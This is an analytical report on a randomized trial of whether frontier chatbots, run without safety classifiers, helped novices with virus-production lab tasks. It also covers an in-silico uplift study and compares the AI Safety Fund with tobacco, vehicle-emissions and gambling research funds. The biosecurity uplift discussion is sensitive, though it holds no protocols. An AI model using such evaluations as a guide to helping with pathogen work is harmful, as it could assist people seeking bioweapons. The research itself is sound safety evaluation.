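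The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch between them. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests. Participants should therefore have been able to use more of the models' capabilities than ordinary customers can.

Participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

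The researchers registered the trial and its main measure before the participants began. They registered the full statistical plan later, but before they knew who was in which group. An independent statistician ran the random assignment. Two couriers, who had no part in the design or analysis, collected the participants' samples and shuffled them so that the people scoring them could not tell which group a sample came from. The participants themselves knew whether they had a chatbot.

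### Four successes against five

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three core tasks) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Core: cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

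The P-value here is the chance that the AI group would do at least this well relative to the internet group if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence, so the P-value for the main measure is far above 0.05.

The difference between the groups in cell culture came close to statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% for the AI group against 62.5% for the other group, with a P-value of 0.025. That comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out may have differed between the two groups. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps of the other tasks.

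After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, and the estimated probability that it helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure in one respect, but it uses far more of the data than the nine completed sequences.

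### What the trial could have missed

With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, also says that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. The researchers planned for 90% power, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few participants completed the sequence that the researchers later calculated the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

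Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Five people in the internet group succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds were

5 ÷ 71 ≈ 0.070.

Doubling this gives about 0.141, which corresponds to a success rate of

0.141 ÷ (1 + 0.141) ≈ 12.3%.

If AI really did raise a novice's chance of completing the sequence from 6.6% to 12.3%, nearly two-thirds of trials like this one would still have reported no significant difference. Even if AI had tripled the odds, about a quarter would have missed the effect. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect, and nearly doubling the number of capable novices would matter a great deal to someone worried about pathogens.

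The trial does make very large effects unlikely. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

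The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But when they imagined a repeat in which AI made success five times as likely, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. AI developers could therefore expect the political consequences to vary considerably with the results.

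### Mid-2025 models, inexperienced users

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, so real misuse would be harder. But participants had only eight weeks, and many were not very good at using the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs. More practice might have helped, but within the AI group, heavy users of the models were not significantly more successful at cell culture than light users. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

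The models tested are now old. The trial began with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to the researcher at METR. The data were six months old when the paper appeared, and scores on the virology test have since risen further.

The participants' conversations with the models provide more direct evidence. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed them for the DNA task with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 had chosen an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which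 is 41% of those 29 but 21% of the original 56, so poor manual skill seems to have stopped fewer people than the original count suggested.

The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory. But much of the failure came from choices that a model could have helped with, and the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect that a future trial could find more uplift. Active Site would have to run one to find out, but the reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

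There is also disagreement about how much protection inexperience ever provided. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump together routine skills, which a novice can learn in days or weeks, and expert judgment, which takes years. They think biosecurity specialists rely too much on routine skills being hard to learn. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without AI, though the researchers had expected it to depend on hands-on teaching. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, so the obstacles are real.

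The trial also covers only novices. A trained biologist stuck on one step might gain more from a model, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The researcher at METR wants trials with expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

### The computer-based study

Eight days after the laboratory trial, another group reported a much larger benefit from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer and let some of them use AI models. They reported that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

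This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is labelled as one. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. That ratio is the better comparison with the laboratory trial's 1.4, and it is still much larger.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without it 5.1%. Human experts had averaged about 22%. The novices probably needed little biology for many of these gains, because they could pass a question to a model and submit its answer, and the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Laboratory work requires more than a correct answer, so both studies can be right.

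The computer-based study is also the smaller of the two. Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the questions for the other six tests. They alternated between having AI and not having it, which is a reasonable way to get more data from a small group, but ten people can't represent all novices. On a long virology problem, the AI group did no better, perhaps because everyone received the most useful scientific paper at the start.

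*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two studies as the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory about this risk with evidence. *Novice Uplift?*, a more hostile commentary on the computer-based study, objects that 17% is still a low score and that none of the work took place in a laboratory. The second objection is stronger, because if experts average 22% on one of the tests, a low score partly reflects how hard the questions are.

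The acknowledgements in Zhang and colleagues' paper do not mention the Forum, the fund or any other outside funder. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, carried out the study with SecureBio and lists the paper among its own laboratory's research. The two organisations presumably covered the cost themselves. Pooled money still contributed indirectly, because the AI Safety Fund had supported the virology test.

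The study with Forum money produced a reassuring result, while the one without it produced an alarming result. One would expect this if funders influenced findings, but these are only two studies, and they measured different things. They also weren't entirely separate. Scale AI helped Active Site with the laboratory trial's operations, and one of SecureBio's scientists both co-wrote the computer-based study and sat on the three-person committee that decided which laboratory participants had attended enough sessions. Zhang and colleagues also cite internal trials by Anthropic in which AI notably helped novices plan to acquire bioweapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. In that case, a developer published an unwelcome result about its own product, though the result again came from planning tasks rather than laboratory work.

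### The "independent" advisory board

Before the results were in, the Frontier Model Forum said that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review them to determine whether and when they would be released. According to Hong and colleagues, the board advised on the trial's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board.

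The paper thanks ten board members by name, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. A reader of the Forum's update would naturally have assumed that the board was independent of the funders, and would not have learned that the Forum had a seat on it. The Forum may have meant that the board was independent of the researchers, which would be fair.

The funders held two of the board's ten seats, so the other eight members could have outvoted them if the board decided by majority. If it required consensus, either funder could have blocked the paper. The researchers do not report which rule the board used. A veto would have mattered most if the trial had found that AI greatly helped novices, because Meserole answers to all six member companies and none of them would have had a competitive reason to insist on publication.

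The funders advised on parts of the design but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The acknowledgements list 15 people from the Forum's six member companies who helped with study design and operations. Active Site would have needed some cooperation from the three companies whose models it used, particularly to get versions without the usual filters. The need for help from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft is less obvious. The paper does not report what any of these people suggested or whether the researchers took their advice.

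The researchers declare no competing interests. None of them lists an AI developer as an employer, so the declaration may well be correct by the usual standards. But Active Site has an interest in keeping its funders. It wants to repeat the trial and says it welcomes collaboration with funders, and few organisations are likely to spend nearly $2 million on such a study. Still, a careful reader can learn from the paper who paid, who sat on the board and who advised, whereas the two bacterial benchmark papers without funding statements don't provide comparable information.

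The trial's design limits what pooling could achieve, because participants moved freely between three companies' models and the researchers reported a single result for all of them. Letting participants switch was realistic, since someone planning harm would not stick to one chatbot, but the main result cannot show which company's model is the most dangerous. It could only be good or bad news for the developers as a group, and pooling helps least with results of that kind.

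### What registration and blinding can settle

A reassuring result suits companies that would like to avoid stricter rules, but the trial's safeguards rule out several of the obvious ways to obtain one improperly. The researchers had registered the main measure, so they could not switch to a more reassuring one afterwards without readers noticing. The scorers did not know which group each participant was in, so they could not mark the AI group harshly. Because Parry and colleagues collected predictions, nobody can now claim that experts had expected a small effect all along.

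After the trial ended, the researchers cut the threshold for success at virus production to a fifth, because the participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They also replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, and a lower threshold gives more people a chance to succeed, so neither change looks like an attempt to hide an effect.

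Several other decisions made uplift easier to find. The researchers used models without classifiers and chose a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage to the AI group and detects one more readily than a two-sided test would. They also reported the partial progress and the pooled estimate, although a team that wanted to reassure the public could have reported only the result of 5.2% against 6.6%.

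Registering a trial does not guard against design choices made beforehand. Here, those included studying novices instead of trained biologists, allowing eight weeks instead of six months, and recruiting about 150 people. With harder tasks or less time, fewer people finish, and a real effect is more likely to go undetected. A funder that understood this could get a reassuring result from an honest trial. There is no sign that this happened here. The researchers had planned for a much higher completion rate, and most outside experts also overestimated it. But the result's most important weakness is its low power, which registration and blinding could not have prevented.

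Publication is also weak evidence of whether the board served the public or the AI companies, since either kind of board would have released this result. A finding that chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed would have been the real test, because the companies would have had the most to lose and the board would have had the best security reasons for delay. The Forum had announced the trial publicly, so publishing nothing would have attracted attention. It could also have promised to release the two main success rates whatever they were, since those figures would not help anyone make a virus.

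Repeating the trial would bring its results up to date and, if the new trial were larger, increase its statistical power. The researcher at METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, with pooled money from AI companies or through government AI safety institutes, and considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, more than the Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year. The money left in the AI Safety Fund would pay for one trial at most.

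## What sponsored research and pooled funds in other industries show

The AI Safety Fund has made only 23 grants, too few to show whether its donors' interests affect what researchers find. Other industries have funded research on their own products for decades. The best evidence on research funded by a single company comes from medicine. Tobacco, vehicle and gambling companies have all paid into joint funds, with very different results.

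### When one company pays

In 2017, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of research on drugs and medical devices. They collected 75 papers, each comparing studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers together covered more than 8,000 trials.

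| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

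A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. Industry studies did better on blinding, and Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to groups or in selective reporting of outcomes. But the sponsored studies more often had conclusions that did not match their results. Similarly, the introduction to Amazon's paper on its Nova Premier model was more reassuring than Nemesys's conclusions.

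The review can't show how much of the difference is bias. A company usually pays for a large trial after promising early results, while a university may test a long shot, so some sponsored products may have been better. Lundh and colleagues think the standard checks miss an industry bias. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Their searches ended in 2015.

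They also did not separate trials with one sponsor from trials with several. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* comes a little closer to the question of pooling. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 80% of the 106 funded by a mixture of industry and other money. The difference could be because donors without a stake dilute a company's influence, or because companies pay alone for the trials they consider most likely to succeed and share the cost of the rest. The other money in a mixed trial also may not come from a rival company.

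### Which questions get money

Sponsors can also get what they want from sound studies by choosing the subject. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes work by Fabbri and colleagues on projects sponsored by the food industry. Of the projects that looked at causes of problems such as obesity and diabetes, 40% concerned a lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. The gap is large and suits companies that sell processed food, but the figures don't prove that the sponsors meant to distract anyone, because exercise does matter to health and nobody knows what the right proportions would be.

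The same article describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. A company that tests its drug this way never has to report that a rival's drug works better. A fund pooled by rival companies could in principle pay for trials that compare their drugs with each other, because a result that hurt one member would help another.

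Similar patterns appear in newer industries. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, two Canadian universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies in November 2018, a month after Canada legalised the drug. Their topics included its medical potential, growing it in cold climates, and its role in addressing the opioid crisis. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, cites a review by Fabbri and colleagues as evidence that industry funding can move whole fields towards commercially useful topics. The evidence on alcohol itself is weaker, because *Alcohol industry involvement in science* reports many researchers' opinions about agenda setting rather than measurements of it.

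### Industry money in AI research

Nobody has done a review like Cochrane's for AI safety, and the existing studies of industry money mostly measure its reach. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers were becoming more numerous and more influential, and that they increasingly cited one another and cited fewer papers without such funding. Industry-funded work also received more engagement at the leading conferences. Citation counts can't show whether companies bought attention for their preferred topics or funded better work with more computing power.

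Researchers also depend on industry for more than money. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language processing, argues that universities' growing need for data and computing power makes them vulnerable to industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists would need to assess their products. A drug company has similar control over data before it sells a drug, but afterwards any hospital can run its own trial.

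A Cochrane-style review of AI would also need reliable statements of who paid for what. Most medical trial reports have them, but AI papers can lack them, even on policy, where readers would most want them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a paper calling for science-based AI policy didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research. The papers on the fund's bacterial benchmark that carry no funding statement would also be a problem, because a reviewer might count them as independent.

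### The Council for Tobacco Research

The most notorious pooled research fund belonged to American cigarette makers. In January 1954, seven of them joined seven other tobacco businesses to form the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. They announced it in hundreds of newspapers and promised objective research into tobacco and health. The members provided all its funding, and their representatives sat on the board that set the budget.

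They had a model for this in the sugar industry, which had set up a research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a historical analysis of the sugar industry's internal documents, reports that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. In 1957 he joined the three-person group that divided the tobacco money among applicants.

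*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* is the testimony the Council's last scientific director gave for the cigarette companies in a federal fraud case. It describes how the Council chose projects. Outside scientists, none of whom had worked for a tobacco company, assessed the applications. By the 1990s, two of them reviewed each full proposal in detail, the whole group discussed it, and everyone scored it from 1 to 5 in a secret ballot. The scientific director then funded the proposals with the best scores, with occasional exceptions to balance subjects. The Council listed its grantees in its annual reports, and the grantees published thousands of papers.

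These arrangements look better than what is publicly known about the AI Safety Fund's. The fund had company experts on its advisory committee, and the Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes only two of the 12 projects from its first round. Yet the Council was not a model of independent research, which suggests that good procedures for choosing grants are not enough to ensure independence.

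But between 1966 and 1990 the Council also handled money for what it called special projects. According to the Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the trial court found that the companies used the Council and separate accounts run by lawyers to jointly pay for research that their lawyers directed and that was "calculated to yield favorable results." It also found that the companies then cited the conclusions as disinterested science without revealing that they had paid for them. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), placed the special projects under the heading of joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers.

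Internal documents had already revealed much of this. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined documents, some supplied by an anonymous source, from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson and other tobacco interests. It concluded that scientific merit had played little role in selecting outside projects, despite the industry's public statements about its review process.

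McAllister was defending an organisation where he had worked for 21 years, so his account deserves some suspicion. It may still be fairly accurate for the ordinary grants. The companies did not need to corrupt those if they could get what they wanted through the special projects, and a respectable grant programme made the special projects easier to hide. But lawyers were involved in the ordinary grants too. McAllister acknowledged that in 1978 the board formally authorised the Council's lawyers to check that projects were within its legal limits. For several years afterwards, lawyers who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some of the applications.

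Even sound grants could help the tobacco companies mislead the public. For more than 40 years they maintained that the link between smoking and lung cancer was unproven and that more research was needed, and a large research programme made this look sincere. They therefore had a reason to want a fund regardless of what it found, as did the AI companies that presented the AI Safety Fund as a promise kept.

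The Council also refused to pay for the studies on which pooling should work best. According to McAllister, it could not fund research comparing the health effects of different cigarette brands, because of limits that he understood to come from antitrust law. Those limits may have been real, but they also suited the companies, which had agreed in 1953 not to compete by implying that their own cigarettes were less risky. Without brand comparisons, hardly any findings could help one company at another's expense, so only the companies' shared interest remained. The AI Safety Fund did not ask for comparisons of companies' safeguards in its biosecurity call either, though there is no evidence that antitrust law was the reason.

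Legal settlements with American states forced the companies to close the Council in 1998, and the 2006 judgment banned them from rebuilding it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. In 2009, an appeals court upheld the findings against the companies but made an exception for the Council, which no longer operated, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009). *Old ways, new means* describes research projects that individual tobacco companies paid for after the Council closed.

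### The Health Effects Institute

Vehicle makers also face regulation that depends on health research, and since 1980 they and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute. According to its *HEI Sponsors* page, the institute typically gets balanced funding from the EPA and the motor vehicle industry. The page lists two dozen makers of vehicles and engines. Oil companies and Open Philanthropy are among the sponsors that support special projects or research programmes.

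The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 11 current directors, none of whom works for a vehicle maker. Most are senior academics or former officials. A research committee of outside scientists helps choose and oversee the studies, and a separate review committee assesses the finished reports. The institute then publishes the results with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not its sponsors like them.

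The hardest test of this arrangement came in the late 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A much larger study, using American Cancer Society data, had found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. When the EPA used these results to justify new limits on fine particles in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so they let the institute organise an independent reanalysis instead.

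The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculations, then tried other statistical models and other possible explanations. In 2000 it reported differences in death rates of 28% and 18%, almost the same as before. It also found complications, including a weaker link among better-educated people and a separate association with sulphur dioxide. The main result, which the vehicle and oil industries had most reason to dislike, still held.

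This is the strongest evidence in the three histories that a pooled fund can publish a finding that hurts all its corporate funders. The institute has continued to publish such findings. In 2025 it published a study by Perry Hystad and colleagues which found that national rules on vehicle emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, but that local measures against traffic congestion appeared to have made little difference.

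The EPA is not a donor without a stake, because it writes the rules and would like evidence that they work. That may be why the arrangement succeeds. Pooling among vehicle makers can't remove an interest they all share, but the regulator's interest pulls the other way. Suppose a finding that pollution is deadly costs the industry 4 units and is worth 4 to the EPA. If each pays half, the pool's stake is

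0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0.

The balance has recently slipped. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the institute's main programme on air pollution fell from $4.30 million to $2.22 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.25 million. The EPA's share of these two sources therefore fell from 45% to 30%. On the same illustrative numbers, the stake would move from −0.4 to

0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 4 = −1.6.

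The EPA did not cut its support overall. Its contracts for energy research, a separate programme on subjects such as oil and gas extraction, more than doubled to $5.14 million. But the institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell by 30%.

The institute was still operating in 2026. Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* includes a call dated November 2026 for an award that gives early-career scientists three years of research money. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, also lists an EPA award towards the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030. A public partner has its own risks. If a government wanted weaker pollution rules, the EPA's interest could match the industry's, and even an equal split of the funding would not offset the industry's influence.

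### British gambling research

In Britain, gambling companies paid for research without any such counterweight. Their licences required them to contribute something each year to research, prevention and treatment but set no minimum, and the government later said some operators had been paying as little as £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that asked companies for 0.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win back. In 2019 the largest operators promised to raise their contributions to 1% over several years.

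Critics, many of them public health researchers, objected that the gambling industry could decide how much to give, and could give less if it disliked the results. Some academics refused the money, which left the research to those who accepted it. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped accepting GambleAware's funding for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with industry-funded services.

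GambleAware replied that operators had no say in what it funded. Its board had once included gambling executives but no longer did. Even so, the charity wanted a compulsory levy, which would give it a predictable income and end the argument about voluntary donations. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, also accepted a levy but pointed out that its largest members already gave a great deal.

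The levy began on 6 April 2025. Operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their yield, with online companies at the top of the range. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year and set aside a fifth of that, roughly £20 million, for research through the public funding body UK Research and Innovation. That annual sum would be well over twice what the AI Safety Fund has awarded in total. GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026.

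The levy deals with free-riding and with threats to withdraw money, but it does not bring in a donor with different interests, because all the money still comes from gambling companies. The companies no longer decide how much to give or which body receives it, though they can still lobby ministers over the rates. This makes the levy a useful test of whether control of the money matters more than its source, but research takes years and it's too early to tell.

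### The AI Safety Fund beside the other three

| Fund | Who paid | Who chose projects | Who could block publication | Was payment compulsory? | Did a body without a stake pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research, 1954–1998 | Cigarette makers and other tobacco businesses | A scientific director, after outside scientists scored proposals; company lawyers for special projects | Grantees published widely, but the court found that the companies suppressed research | No | No |
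| Health Effects Institute, since 1980 | Vehicle and engine makers, and the EPA | The institute, with committees of outside scientists | No sponsor | No | Partly; the EPA sells no vehicles but writes the rules |
| British gambling research before April 2025 | Gambling operators | Mainly GambleAware | GambleAware, for work it commissioned | Yes, but any amount would do | Almost none |
| British gambling levy, since April 2025 | Gambling operators | UK Research and Innovation | No operator | Yes, at fixed rates | No, but a public body spends the money |
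| AI Safety Fund under Meridian, 2023–2025 | Four AI developers and four philanthropic partners | Meridian, with advice from a committee that included company experts | Unknown | No | Yes; share unknown |
| AI Safety Fund under the Forum, since 2025 | The same donors | The Forum; reviewers unknown | Unknown | No | Yes; share unknown |

Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund resembled GambleAware in its later years. In both cases, an outside charity held money from companies that could stop giving, and said it was independent of them. The AI Safety Fund also had philanthropic donors, an advantage that GambleAware largely lacked, though the size of that advantage is unknown.

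The change of management in 2025 moved the fund's formal structure closer to the tobacco Council's. Each member company appoints a director to the Forum's board, much as each cigarette maker had representatives on the Council's. Nothing suggests that the Forum has run secret projects or suppressed anything. The Forum says it used a rigorous review process for the second round, but that offers little reassurance, because the Council had one too and outsiders still learned about its special projects mainly from leaked papers and lawsuits.

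The fund's philanthropists also have much less leverage than the EPA. They paid into a one-off fund and have no seats on the Forum's board. The EPA is a large continuing sponsor of the institute and can refuse to use research it does not trust, which gives the vehicle makers a reason to keep the institute credible.

### Where the comparison fails

The AI Safety Fund is tiny next to these bodies. The Health Effects Institute had revenue of $13.3 million in a single year, more than the fund has had in total. A small record also makes bias almost impossible to detect. Suppose that 60% of independent studies in a field came out in industry's favour, and that sponsorship had the effect Cochrane measured in medicine. The fund's studies would then favour industry about 76% of the time. If each of its 23 grants produced one clear result, the standard error of that percentage would be

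√(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 23) ≈ 0.089,

or about nine percentage points. The gap of 16 points would be less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

It is also less clear which results an AI developer would favour. A drug company wants its drug to work, and a cigarette maker wanted smoking to look safe, but an alarming result can serve as advertising for an AI developer, as with the virology benchmark. Cigarette companies denied the danger of smoking for decades. Comparing AI developers to them would be unfair if it implied that the developers are hiding something similar, because they have announced the dangers of their products.

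A bigger difference is that a biosecurity funder can have a good public-interest reason to withhold research. The tobacco companies had none, so their suppression of research was damning once it came to light. Publishing everything, as the Health Effects Institute does, would be reckless for some of the AI Safety Fund's work, and an appendix missing from a paper it funded would not show bad faith.

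The reanalysis of the Harvard data is a partial answer. Krewski's team examined confidential records that nobody could publish, then made its conclusions public. A similar team could examine a restricted benchmark and report whether the published scores are correct. But the air pollution reanalysis took about three years, and developers would release several generations of AI models in that time.

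The three histories are not a representative sample either. The tobacco documents became public through leaks and lawsuit settlements, and other pooled funds may have behaved as badly without being sued, or behaved well without anyone writing about it. The institute and the Council also had different funders, boards and kinds of research, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one rule.
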